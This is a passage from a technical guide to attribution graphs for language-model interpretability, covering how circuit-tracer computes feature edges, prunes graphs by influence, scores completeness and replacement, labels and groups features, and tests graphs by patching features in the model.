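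The weight of 0.75 between "France" and "say Paris" comes from a single path through one attention head. The head's OV matrix transforms the decoder vector of "France", and the dot product of the result with the encoder vector of "say Paris" is 1.5. The head attends from the last position to "Lyon" with an attention weight of 0.5, and 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. If the attention weight had been only 0.1, the weight between the features would have been 0.15 and the edge 4 × 0.15 = 0.6, but the graph wouldn't show why the head attended less.

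All the edges fit into an adjacency matrix, a table with one row for each target and one column for each source:

| Target | "Lyon" | "capital" | Error 1 | Error 2 | France | Say a capital | Say Paris | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Say a capital | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 3.0 |
| Say Paris | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | – | 5.0 |
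| Logit "Paris" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Each row adds up to the target's pre-activation, and for an active feature this is also its activation.

Numbers in different rows can't be compared directly because they are in different units. If one doubled the encoder vector and threshold of "France" and halved its decoder vector, the transcoder's output would stay the same. The activation of "France" would be 8 instead of 4, and its incoming edges would be 6.0 and 2.0. Its outgoing edges wouldn't change, because the doubled activation and the halved decoder cancel out. So although the edges from "Lyon" to "France" and from "France" to "say Paris" are both 3.0, we can't conclude that they are equally strong. Numbers within a row can be compared, which is one reason the pruning step in the next section turns each target's incoming edges into shares before combining them.

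### Where the linearity ends

Everything between one feature and the next is linear in the local replacement model. The features themselves are not, because each has a threshold.

In the Lyon example, suppose someone sets "France" to zero and leaves the tokens and error nodes unchanged. The pre-activation of "say Paris" falls from 5.0 to 2.0. If its threshold is 1, the feature stays active at 2.0 and contributes 1.6 to the logit. The logit drops by 3.4, which matches the effect calculated from the edges: 1.0 directly, plus 4 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 2.4 through "say Paris". But if the threshold is 2.5, "say Paris" switches off and the logit drops by 5.0. The edges are the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from them which drop to expect.

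A blog post, *One Nonlinearity Left*, tests this on a toy cross-layer transcoder with 8 layers of 96 features each and no attention. On the original input, the incoming edges added up to every pre-activation with an error of at most about 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding. The author then suppressed one feature in layer 1 and compared the changes that the graph predicted with the real ones. Their cosine similarity was 0.997 after one layer, 0.796 after two and 0.483 after six. Freezing the normalization in the real run as well raised the last two figures only to 0.808 and 0.517, so most of the disagreement came from features crossing their thresholds, as about 20 of the 96 in each layer did.

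These figures probably exaggerate how quickly predictions fail in a real graph. About 40% of the toy's features were active at once, whereas Ameisen and colleagues had around a hundred active per token out of as many as 10 million. But attention patterns can change in a real model, which is a source of error the toy lacks. Still, the toy shows that an edge can describe one run exactly and be a poor predictor of what happens after an intervention.

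### Choosing what the graph explains

The library needs one or more targets before it can compute any edges. By default, it takes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller set of top tokens covers 95% of the probability. If the model gives one token a probability of 96%, the graph has a single logit node.

Gemma-2-2B is less certain on the Dallas prompt. Hanna and colleagues reported probabilities for its top five tokens, which add up to about 65%. The fifth has a probability of 3.6%, and none of the next five can be more likely than that, so the top ten cover at most 83% and the limit of ten applies. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which applied the method to Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the top tokens usually reached 95% before the limit of ten.

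The input vector for a logit node is the token's unembedding vector minus the average unembedding vector across the vocabulary. The node therefore measures how far the token's logit is above the average logit. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so a feature that raised all logits by 2 would have no effect on the prediction. Subtracting the average removes this uniform effect from the graph.

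A graph of the "Paris" logit therefore shows why "Paris" scores higher than an average token. Much of the graph may be of little interest, since features for "a place name comes next" or "this is English text" also raise many other candidates. To find out why the model scored "Paris" above "Marseille", an analyst can instead target the difference between the two logits, which circuit-tracer also supports. Each edge into this target is the edge into "Paris" minus the edge into "Marseille". Suppose "France" contributes 1.0 directly to both logits, and "say Paris" contributes 4.0 to "Paris" and nothing to "Marseille". The direct edge from "France" then disappears, and the edge from "say Paris" stays at 4.0. "France" remains in the graph only as an input to "say Paris".

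The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For "Austin" at 0.441 and "Texas" at 0.041, it is about 2.4. Changing the target doesn't affect the edges between features, which depend only on the prompt and the transcoders. But it can change which features remain after pruning, so graphs of the same prompt with different targets may look quite different.

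Logit differences are most useful for choices between close alternatives, such as "is" and "are", where most of what raises one also raises the other. However, the analyst has to choose the alternative, and the graph for "Paris" minus "Marseille" may differ from the graph for "Paris" minus "the". A positive edge is also ambiguous, because it can come from a feature that raises "Paris" or from one that lowers "Marseille". A second graph that keeps the two logits separate resolves the ambiguity.

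Even a difference doesn't fully explain why the model *didn't* give another answer, a problem Lindsey and colleagues list as open. Inactive features have no nodes, so if something earlier in the model kept a "say Marseille" feature just below its threshold, neither the feature nor the negative edges into it would appear.

The target can be any direction in the residual stream, not just a logit, and version 0.5.0 of circuit-tracer includes a demonstration. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests using directions for broader behaviour, such as refusing a request, which a model can express with many different first words. One could find such a direction by subtracting the average activation on prompts that the model answers from the average on prompts that it refuses. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from the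 residual stream. The resulting graph traces the features that make the concept detectable on a particular prompt. However, a probe can detect information that the model never uses, so even a correct graph of a probe's score could have little to do with the next token.

For most questions about a known answer, attributing from a single token is enough. To study rhyme, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* cut each couplet off just before its last word and attributed from the logit of the rhyming word that the model then produced.

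### One backward pass for each target

To compute the edges into one target, the library places the target's input vector at the point where the target reads the residual stream. It then runs a backward pass, the procedure that normally computes gradients during training, through the frozen model. This multiplies the vector by the Jacobian for each earlier layer and position. For each source, the library takes the dot product of the result at the source's location with the source's output vector, then multiplies it by the source's activation.

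For "say Paris", the backward pass starts with the feature's encoder vector at the last position. At the position of "Lyon", it produces a vector whose dot product with the decoder vector of "France" is 0.75. Multiplying this by the activation of "France", which is 4, gives an edge of 3.0 from "France" to "say Paris". The same pass gives the edges from "say a capital" and the error node, filling an entire row of the adjacency matrix. Repeating the pass for "France", "say a capital" and the logit completes the matrix.

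An older way to find important features was to set each active one to zero and run the model again. With $n$ active features, this takes $n$ forward passes and gives only each feature's total effect on the output. The backward method also needs about $n$ passes, but it gives all the direct connections between the features. Researchers had already used gradients to estimate the results of these repeated runs faster, although Hanna and colleagues describe the estimates as lower in quality. Here the gradients are exact because everything they pass through is linear.

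### Cost, memory and the limit on nodes

Ameisen and colleagues note that the compute needed for a graph is proportional to the number of active features, because each one is a target that needs a backward pass. That number grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. Each pass also takes more compute on a longer prompt, so without a limit, doubling the length would at least quadruple the total compute.

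The matrix grows just as quickly. In a 26-layer model whose PLTs have 10 active features per layer, each token adds 260 features, 26 error nodes and one embedding node. At four bytes per entry, a full matrix takes about 0.13 GB for a prompt of 20 tokens, 3.3 GB for 100 tokens and 330 GB for 1,000.

For this reason, circuit-tracer computes the incoming edges of at most 7,500 features by default. At 260 active features per token, a prompt exceeds this limit at the 29th token. With transcoders that have 100 active features per layer, such as the denser ones in Gemma Scope 2, it would exceed the limit at the third.

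To select features, the library first computes the incoming edges of the logits. It then estimates the influence of each feature found so far, meaning the feature's share in the output over all paths, and computes the incoming edges of the most influential ones. The new edges change the estimates, so the library updates the ranking from time to time and continues until it reaches the limit. In the version Ameisen and colleagues describe, features whose incoming edges haven't been computed yet count as error nodes in these estimates.

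*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* justifies the limit on the grounds that the remaining features are unlikely to be important. That seems reasonable for prompts of a few dozen tokens, but at 1,000 tokens, 7,500 features would be less than 3% of those active in the example above. The limit would do little harm if graphs for long texts depend on a few token positions, but it could remove much of the computation if they depend on many. Lindsey and colleagues consider this an open question. The limit also means that rows no longer add up exactly, since each falls short by the contribution of the omitted features.

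Computing a graph for a short prompt is fast. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports a few seconds per graph for Qwen3-0.6B and a minute or two for the 14B model. Its full set of experiments, on hundreds of prompts, takes about one day on an Nvidia H200 with 140 GB of memory, whereas training a large CLT can take thousands of GPU-hours. The paper also recommends having 3 TB of disk space.

Computing a graph can take much longer when the prompt includes an image. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), one graph for a simple question about a picture took 20 minutes on an H100, with the same limit of 7,500 features. Much of that time is probably due to the image, which occupies many token positions. Gemma 3 lets image tokens attend to later image tokens as well as earlier ones, so the researchers had to adapt the graphs.

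*CodeCircuit* (2026) used graphs of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B to judge whether code written by a language model was correct. It raised the feature limit to 8,192 but skipped prompts longer than 550 characters, probably about 150 tokens. This is a serious restriction for a study of code because many functions are longer than that.

The command-line version of circuit-tracer lets users set all of these limits. The values below are the defaults:

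```
circuit-tracer attribute \
  --prompt "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in" \
  --transcoder_set gemma \
  --max_n_logits 10 \
  --desired_logit_prob 0.95 \
  --max_feature_nodes 7500 \
  --batch_size 256 \
  --graph_output_path dallas.pt
```

The batch size is the number of targets that the library processes at once. With a batch size of 256, the library needs about 30 batches to cover 7,500 features. *CodeCircuit* used a batch size of 64, which needs less memory but takes 128 batches to cover its 8,192 features.

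If the GPU runs out of memory, the batch size is the first thing to reduce, because it affects the speed but not the graph. The `--offload` option, which moves parts of the model to ordinary memory or to disk during the computation, also leaves the edges unchanged. Switching to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, saves memory but introduces rounding errors, so rows add up less precisely. Both *CodeCircuit* and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* used bfloat16. Lowering `--max_feature_nodes` should come last, since it removes features from the graph. Shortening the prompt is often a better solution, as long as the model still makes the same prediction.

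## Pruning the graph, scoring it and naming its parts

The graph that `attribute` saves is too large to read. A 20-token prompt can easily give more than 5,000 nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can have millions of edges. Most nodes and edges have almost no effect on the output, so circuit-tracer can drop the least important ones before anyone looks at the graph. The analyst then has to work out what the remaining features stand for and group those that do the same job.

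### Influence on the output

The edges into a logit node are a poor guide to which nodes to keep, because they show only direct contributions. In the Lyon example, the answer depends on the token "Lyon", even though that token has no edge to the "Paris" logit.

Influence also counts indirect routes. The calculation starts by replacing every edge in the adjacency matrix with its absolute value and dividing each row by its sum. Each entry is then the share of a target's input that comes from one source. "Say Paris", for example, gets 0.6 of its input from "France", 0.3 from "say a capital" and 0.1 from an error node.

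The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If $A$ is the matrix of shares, with targets as rows and sources as columns, $A^2$ holds the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ that of all three-step paths, and so on. Adding them up gives the influence matrix:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The sum ends because edges only run forward through the model, and the expression on the right computes it with a single matrix inversion. A node's influence on the output is its entry in the logit's row of $B$. If there are several logit nodes, its influence is the average of its entries in their rows, weighted by token probability.

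"France" has a direct share of 0.2 in the "Paris" logit and an indirect share of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 through "say Paris", so its influence is 0.68. The same calculation for every node gives:

| Node | Shares of its input | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Say Paris | France 0.6, say a capital 0.3, error 2 0.1 | 0.80 |
| France | "Lyon" 0.75, error 1 0.25 | 0.68 |
| "Lyon" | – | 0.51 |
| Say a capital | "capital" 1.0 | 0.24 |
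| "capital" | – | 0.24 |
| Error 1 | – | 0.17 |
| Error 2 | – | 0.08 |

You can picture these numbers as a random walk. The walk starts at the logit and steps back from each node to one of that node's inputs, with a probability equal to the input's share, until it reaches a token or an error node. A node's influence is the probability that the walk passes through it.

Ameisen and colleagues checked this measure on 20 prompts by switching off each feature in turn and recording how much the model's output distribution changed. Influence predicted the size of the change better than the feature's direct edge to the logit did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation did.

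Taking absolute values makes a suppressing edge count the same as a promoting one of equal size. If another feature lowered the "Paris" logit by 1.0, its share would be one sixth, the same as that of the direct edge from "France", which raises the logit by 1.0. Two features that contribute +3 and −3 to the same target cancel out, but both would rank high. Influence therefore measures how much a node is involved in the computation, and a high value doesn't mean that the node favours the answer. Setting negative edges to zero instead, which Ameisen and colleagues mention as an alternative, would hide suppression. The analyst can still read the sign of each edge that survives pruning, but has to combine the signs along a path to tell whether the path raises or lowers the logit.

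### Dropping nodes and edges

The algorithm sorts the nodes by influence and keeps the most influential ones until their combined influence reaches a chosen fraction of the total. It then recalculates the shares for the remaining nodes and prunes the edges in the same way, sorting them by score. An edge's score is its share multiplied by the influence of its target, so in the full Lyon graph the edge from "France" to "say Paris" scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

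Anthropic's default pruning thresholds are 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges. Ameisen and colleagues call these values arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to make graphs readable without losing important paths. These settings typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. Birardi and Paulo (2026) used the same node threshold but a lower edge threshold, 0.85, to make graphs of Gemma-2-2B through Neuronpedia for *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*.

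Pruning can remove part of the explanation, as the Lyon example shows. The influences in the table add up to 2.72. "Say Paris", "France" and "Lyon" make up 73% of this total, and adding "say a capital" would bring the share to 82%. Under the pseudocode that Ameisen and colleagues published, a threshold of 0.8 therefore keeps only the chain from "Lyon" through "France" and "say Paris" to the logit, which doesn't explain why the model named a capital. Raising the threshold to 0.95 restores "say a capital" and the token "capital" but still leaves out both error nodes. A single node has far less weight in a real graph, but a route made up of many weak features could disappear in the same way.

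### The replacement and completeness scores

Error nodes leave gaps even in an unpruned graph. Two scores measure how large these gaps are.

The replacement score is the fraction of influence that comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. In the Lyon example, the tokens have an influence of 0.51 + 0.24 = 0.75 and the error nodes have 0.17 + 0.08 = 0.25, so the score is 0.75. The score is also the probability that the random walk ends at a token.

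The completeness score asks of each node how much of its input comes from something other than an error node, and then averages the answers, giving influential nodes more weight:

$$C = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

Here $I_t$ is the influence of node $t$ (for a logit node, its probability) and $e_t$ is the share of its input that comes from error nodes. For the Lyon graph, with the "Paris" logit given a weight of 1, the calculation is

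$$C = \frac{1 \times 1 + 0.80 \times 0.9 + 0.68 \times 0.75 + 0.24 \times 1}{1 + 0.80 + 0.68 + 0.24} = \frac{2.47}{2.72} \approx 0.91$$

This score averages over only the nodes that have inputs. A program that also included token and error nodes, treating their missing inputs as free of error, would report 0.93. Small differences between scores from different tools may therefore reflect only how each tool computes the average.

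In the random walk, completeness is the fraction of steps that don't land on an error node. The average walk in the Lyon graph has 2.72 steps, and a quarter of walks end at an error, so about 9% of steps land on one. If walks were longer but the same fraction ended at an error, completeness would be higher.

This helps explain a comparison by Ameisen and colleagues. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", they made one graph with a CLT and one with PLTs, each with 10 million features. Completeness was almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78, but the replacement score was 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for the PLTs. If both scores follow the definitions above, the average walk has about 2.0 steps in the CLT graph and 2.9 in the PLT graph. Individual nodes look nearly as well explained in the PLT graph, but an analyst who keeps tracing backwards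 is much more likely to end up at an error node. The replacement score is therefore more relevant for anyone who wants to trace the answer all the way back to the prompt.

Both scores also apply to pruned graphs if the dropped nodes count as errors. The Lyon graph pruned to a single chain has a replacement score of 0.51 and a completeness score of 0.80. Ameisen and colleagues give a series for a real prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

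| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 55 nodes to 236 adds a modest 0.17 to the completeness score and a lot of extra reading, but the default graph leaves out 30% of the weighted input. A sensible compromise is to start with the smaller graph and raise the threshold if an expected step is missing.

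The same threshold can produce graphs of very different sizes with other models and transcoders. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a threshold of 0.7 on Gemma-2-2B with the Gemma Scope PLTs, which left about 585 features per graph. They had to lower the threshold to 0.4 to leave between 40 and 80.

### Path length

PLT graphs are larger partly because their paths are longer. For an analogy about capitals, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with Anthropic's CLT and 3.7 with its PLTs. The difference comes largely from repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the CLT graph, features in layer 1 replaced the whole chain.

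This repetition may offset growth in the residual stream. In many models, the stream grows steadily from layer to layer, so after normalization anything written early gets weaker unless later layers amplify it. One CLT feature can do all of this amplification, whereas PLTs need a new feature in each layer.

Short paths are easier to read and less likely to be interrupted by a missing feature. If a PLT graph lacks one feature in a chain of seven, the analyst can't trace the chain any further back. But short paths can also hide real steps. In the Copenhagen example, the PLT graph showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which features for the city and the country reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT graph showed none of this, which is a fault if the original model takes these steps. The Gemma Scope PLTs are likely to produce long chains of near-identical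 features, and an analyst can usually treat each chain as one step.

### Naming a feature

The analyst names a feature by looking at the texts on which it is strongly active, the tokens it directly promotes or suppresses, and its neighbours in the graph. How useful each of these is depends largely on where the feature is in the model.

Features in early layers often respond to one token or a few closely related ones, and the texts are usually enough to name these *input features*. Features in late layers often promote a particular next token. Analysts call these *output features* and label them "say X". The list of promoted tokens matters more for naming output features, because the highlighted words in the texts can be misleading. Patel and colleagues describe a feature from a Dallas graph that promotes tokens such as "Washington", "Beijing" and "Canberra". It is active on words such as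 "in", "from" and "the" just before place names, so "say a capital city" is a better label than the grammar label those words alone would suggest.

Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to name. They may respond to a topic, a relation or a kind of situation that no token reliably identifies. To name one, the analyst often has to look at which features feed into it and which ones it activates. Ameisen and colleagues found that even imperfect labels were enough to reveal a lot of structure.

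A label can also be accurate in general but unhelpful for the prompt being studied. One feature in the same Dallas graph is active on the word "capital" in texts about loans and financial markets. It probably responds to the word regardless of its meaning, so labeling it "finance" would add a confusing step to a graph about cities.

Arithmetic is one of the few areas where researchers can check labels thoroughly. There are only 10,000 possible prompts for sums of two numbers below 100, so Ameisen and colleagues could plot each feature's activation on all of them. They found many mistakes they had made by relying on example texts. One feature was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. They had thought it represented any sum ending in 5, because a number ending in 5 tended to follow in the texts, but it wasn't active for 7 + 8. They also had trouble telling apart features for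 rough magnitudes at different scales.

The mislabelled feature was part of the right calculation, but its label presented an intermediate step as the result. This error is serious because the diagram is meant to show intermediate steps. Similar mistakes would be much harder to catch in features about topics such as refusal or geography, because nobody can list every possible input for them.

### Grouping features into supernodes

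A graph usually has too many features to read one by one, even when they are well labelled, and many of them do almost the same thing. In a graph for the invented name "National Digital Analytics Group", three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalization. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, and all three features had positive edges to the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore combined them into one supernode. Users can do this on Neuronpedia-style graphs by holding down the G key and clicking on the nodes, according to *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, the package page for circuit-tracer.

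No fixed rule determines which features belong together. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote or their edges, depending on what they wanted to show. Ideally, the members of a group promote each other and affect later nodes in the same direction. The team tried clustering features automatically by decoder vectors and by the adjacency matrix, but neither method produced all the groups they needed.

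The edge between two supernodes is a weighted average. If $N_s$ is the source group and $N_t$ the target group,

$$A_{N_s \to N_t} = \frac{\sum_{t \in N_t} f_t \sum_{s \in N_s} A_{t,s}}{\sum_{t \in N_t} f_t}$$

where $A_{t,s}$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from $s$, and $f_t$ is the share that comes from outside the target group. The weights $f_t$ reduce the effect of members that mostly repeat other members. Suppose a "France" group had two features, one with all of its input from "Lyon" and another with 20% from "Lyon" and 80% from the first feature. A plain average would put the group's share from "Lyon" at 0.6. With weights of 1 and 0.2, it is (1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2) / 1.2 = 0.87, which better reflects where the group's information comes from.

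Grouping matters partly because the transcoder often lacks a single feature for a concept that interests the analyst. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found that each feature that promotes "during" was active on only some of them. This is feature splitting, where a transcoder divides one concept among several narrower features. The features became more specialized as the transcoder grew, so although a larger transcoder reproduces the model better, it may need more grouping. A related problem is feature absorption, where specific features take over cases from a general one. The general feature might then represent, for example, all US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

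Grouping features into supernodes repairs some of this damage, but it also gives the analyst considerable freedom. For the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, Ameisen and colleagues included in a supernode a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan", because it played a relevant role on that prompt. This may well be right, but a reader who sees only the group's label can't tell. Different members of a group may also be active on different prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism.

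The finished diagram usually leaves out much of the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their simplified diagrams because these omit necessary but dull parts, such as features that activate on maths problems. Birardi and Paulo report scores for one human-made example, the Dallas diagram on Neuronpedia, which has 21 features in five supernodes. Its completeness score is 0.70 and its replacement score is 0.30. Although the diagram is easy to follow, most of the influence therefore passes through parts of the graph that it doesn't show.

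### Grouping by activation on test prompts

Fully annotating a graph by hand takes an experienced researcher one to two hours, so several teams have tried to automate the work. Birardi and Paulo's method, probe prompting, groups features by how they behave on a few short texts related to the original prompt. For the Dallas prompt, a language model wrote five probes, including "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". Birardi and Paulo then measured every feature's activation on each probe.

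Fixed rules turn these measurements into one of four roles:

- A feature that peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes detects that word.
- One that is at least twice as strong on function words, such as "is" or "the", as on any content word is a "say X" feature, provided it is in layer 7 or later. The rules take X from a nearby content word.
- A feature that is active across much of the text, without a clear peak, stands for a relationship.
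- Most others, which peak on several related content words, stand for a broader concept.

Features with the same role and name form a supernode. Probes help when the original prompt gives little evidence of a feature's role. For example, one feature in layer 20 is weakly active on the final "is" of the original prompt. In a probe that ends "is the capital city", its activation jumps from about 4 to about 63 on the "the" before "capital", so its name under the rules is "say capital".

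In the Dallas graph, made with the larger of Gemma-2-2B's CLTs, this method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. The completeness score was 0.83 and the replacement score was 0.53, both well above those of the human-made diagram. But the automatic version contains about 22 times as many features, and both scores tend to rise as more features are included. The comparison therefore shows that the method can cover more of the graph, but it doesn't show whether its groups are better.

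Swap tests, in which the researchers suppressed the groups for one place and boosted those for another, are more informative about the groups. With 49 other states as starting points, boosting the automatically made Dallas groups redirected the answer to Austin in 40 cases, compared with 38 for the human-made groups and none for random features. The method also worked for other kinds of question, but unevenly:

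| Question | Swaps that worked | With random features |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a state | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a book, from a character | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a company, from a product | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painter, from a painting | 18.9% | 1.1% |

For these rates, a swap counted as successful if any of seven combinations of groups worked after a search for a suitable strength. When Birardi and Paulo always changed all three groups at a fixed strength, the rate for state capitals was about 31%. The random features had fewer attempts than the labelled groups, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. The groups seem to contain features with the expected effect, at least for simple factual questions.

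A single mid-range GPU can process a prompt in 14 to 24 minutes, and anyone can trace each label to the rule that produced it. However, the researchers adjusted the thresholds using pilot graphs and didn't test how much the results depend on those thresholds. The rules also rely on a list of 87 English function words, and they produced incoherent groups on a French prompt until the researchers added French words to the list.

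### Annotation by a language model

Patel and colleagues used a simpler method, with GPT-5 mini grouping the features. GPT-5 mini first wrote a short description of each feature in a Gemma-2-2B graph, based on five example texts and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorted the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigned the rest in batches of 50, and merged groups or dropped irrelevant ones. This cost about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one of about 585.

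The individual descriptions were fairly good. A language model that was shown the evidence for a feature and ten descriptions picked the right one 80% of the time. The researchers assessed the groups on 15 graphs that people had annotated for circuit-tracer. In one test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick which one of ten feature descriptions belonged to a member of the group. In the other, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activate the group's features.

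| Groups made by | Features grouped | Finding the feature | Finding the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.7 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 26.9 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 100 features | 48.5 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 207.5 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random choice | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

GPT-5 mini's large advantage in finding features is probably misleading. It formed its groups from the same kind of descriptions that appear in this test, whereas people could also use the example texts and the structure of the graph. The test also took its wrong answer options from ungrouped features, which are easy to rule out once the model has grouped everything relevant. This may explain some of the rise to 93.4%. The test with raw texts is fairer, and the two are practically equal on it.

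Patel and colleagues then took 100 prompts of the form "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", half about US states and half about countries. In 97 of the graphs, GPT-5 mini produced a group for the intermediate state or country. It missed relevant features in two of the others, and the last had none after pruning. The result is impressive, but the task suits the method. GPT-5 mini was given the prompt and the predicted answer, could surely have named the state without the graph, and was instructed to preserve intermediate steps. Still, suppressing the groups it found generally made the correct capital less likely and boosting them made it more likely, so the evidence for the groups goes beyond their plausible names.

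Addition was much harder. On roughly 200 addition prompts, GPT-5 mini produced 1,885 groups. Another language model judged that 65% of the groups described tokens in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign, and that 29% simply promoted numbers. Only 12 groups, fewer than 1%, described a step in the arithmetic. A sample of 20 of these graphs still scored 87% on the feature test. A group called "digits" can be coherent without explaining how the model adds, so high scores on such tests are a weak reason to trust an annotated graph.

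Some of the method's limitations come from its instructions, which require GPT-5 mini to ignore grammatical features and rule out groups such as "say 'is'". But for one of the 15 reference prompts, "The girl that the teacher sees", the graph should explain the answer "is". The method also ignores each feature's layer, position in the prompt and edges, all of which a human analyst would normally use.

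*ADAG* (2026) makes more use of the graph's structure. It groups MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, rather than transcoder features, by their attributions, meaning which parts of the input affect them and which outputs they affect. Claude Opus 4.6 then summarizes each group from descriptions of these inputs and outputs. When Patel and colleagues applied their own method to neuron graphs of Gemma-2-2B, GPT-5 mini placed only 22% of the neurons in groups, compared with 60% of transcoder features. For a question about Burlington, the neuron version had no group for Vermont, although the transcoder version did.

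Cheap annotation also lets researchers look for interesting graphs without choosing the prompts by hand. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia, which at 5 cents each would cost about $50. GPT-5.4 rated how surprising each graph was, and the researchers looked at ten of the highest rated and considered two worth presenting. In one, the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and the graph contained several groups about rivers, although the passage doesn't mention water. When they let the model keep writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River". They reviewed too few graphs to know how many good examples the ratings missed.

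## Testing a graph by changing features in the model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so researchers have to intervene on the original model to test whether the graph describes it too. In the Lyon example, the hypothesis is that "France" activates "say Paris", which raises the logit for "Paris". If this is right, turning "France" down should weaken "say Paris" and make "Paris" less likely. It should not change "say a capital", because that feature gets all its input from the token "capital".

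Hanna and Mueller tested Llama-3.2-1B this way, as Lindsey and colleagues report. The fragment "Because the suspect changed the file" can continue with "he was arrested", which makes the file the object of "changed", or with "was discarded", which makes it the subject of a new clause. The model has features that mark the end of a clause or the subject of a sentence. When the researchers changed these features, the model continued the fragment differently. Example texts could have suggested the features' labels, but the intervention was needed to show that the features affect how the model parses the sentence.

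### Changing a feature the original model doesn't have

Transcoder features aren't part of the original model, so nobody can switch one off directly. Instead, the researcher changes the MLP outputs by the amount that the feature contributes to them. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ on the prompt and the researcher wants it to be $a_s'$, the new MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\tilde{y}^\ell = y^\ell + (a_s' - a_s)\, W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$$

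Here $y^\ell$ is the MLP's true output, including whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The intervention leaves that error as it was.

Papers often give the new value as the old value times a steering factor $M$. The change is then $(M-1)\,a_s$ times the decoder vector, so a factor of 0 subtracts the feature's contribution once, −1 subtracts it twice and −4 subtracts it five times.

In circuit-tracer, the user gives the new activation itself. This example, adapted from Hanna and colleagues, sets feature 3829 in layer 8 to 5.0 at position 3:

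```python
prompt = "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of"
old_logits, old_acts = model.get_activations(prompt)

changes = [(8, 3, 3829, 5.0)]   # layer, position, feature, new value
new_logits, new_acts = model.feature_intervention(prompt, changes)
```

The function returns the new logits and activations of all features, so the user can check intermediate steps as well as the answer. A group needs one entry for each feature at each position. The web address of an annotated graph contains its groups, so the user doesn't have to copy the feature numbers by hand. For Gemma-2-2B, Neuronpedia also has a "Steer" button, which appears in the subgraph once the user pins a node.

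### Constrained, iterative and direct-effects patching

A per-layer feature writes to a single MLP output, so the researcher can change that output and let the later layers run. A cross-layer feature writes to several MLP outputs, and Ameisen and colleagues point out that adding the change at each of these layers as the model runs can count the feature's effect twice.

Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes one unit to the output of layer 2 and one unit to the output of layer 3. In the original model, the layer 3 MLP writes its unit because it reads the one from layer 2. If a researcher adds the feature's unit at layer 2, the layer 3 MLP adds its own unit in response. If the researcher also adds the feature's unit at layer 3, that layer contributes two units instead of one. Over many layers, the excess can become large.

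Constrained patching avoids this by stopping the MLPs from responding while the researcher makes the change:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, feature activations and attention patterns.
2. Choose the new feature values and a range of layers.
3. Calculate the new MLP output for every layer in the range with the equation above.
4. Run the model again, clamping the MLP outputs in the range to these values and the attention patterns to the recorded ones. The MLPs after the range run normally.
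5. Compare the later features and the logits with those from the first run.

In the example, layer 3 now contributes exactly one unit. The drawback is that effects can't build on each other inside the range. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, a change in layer 1 may alter the input to a feature in layer 3, but the clamped MLP output in layer 3 won't change in response.

Iterative patching lets a change to a feature have knock-on effects inside the patched range. As Ameisen and colleagues describe it, the researcher recalculates the features at each layer in the range and decodes them to get the input for the next layer. The transcoder makes errors every time it encodes and decodes, and these can cascade. The effects inside the range also come from the replacement model, so they are weak evidence about the original. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing edges, but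 Hanna and colleagues made iterative patching the default in circuit-tracer, with constrained patching as an option.

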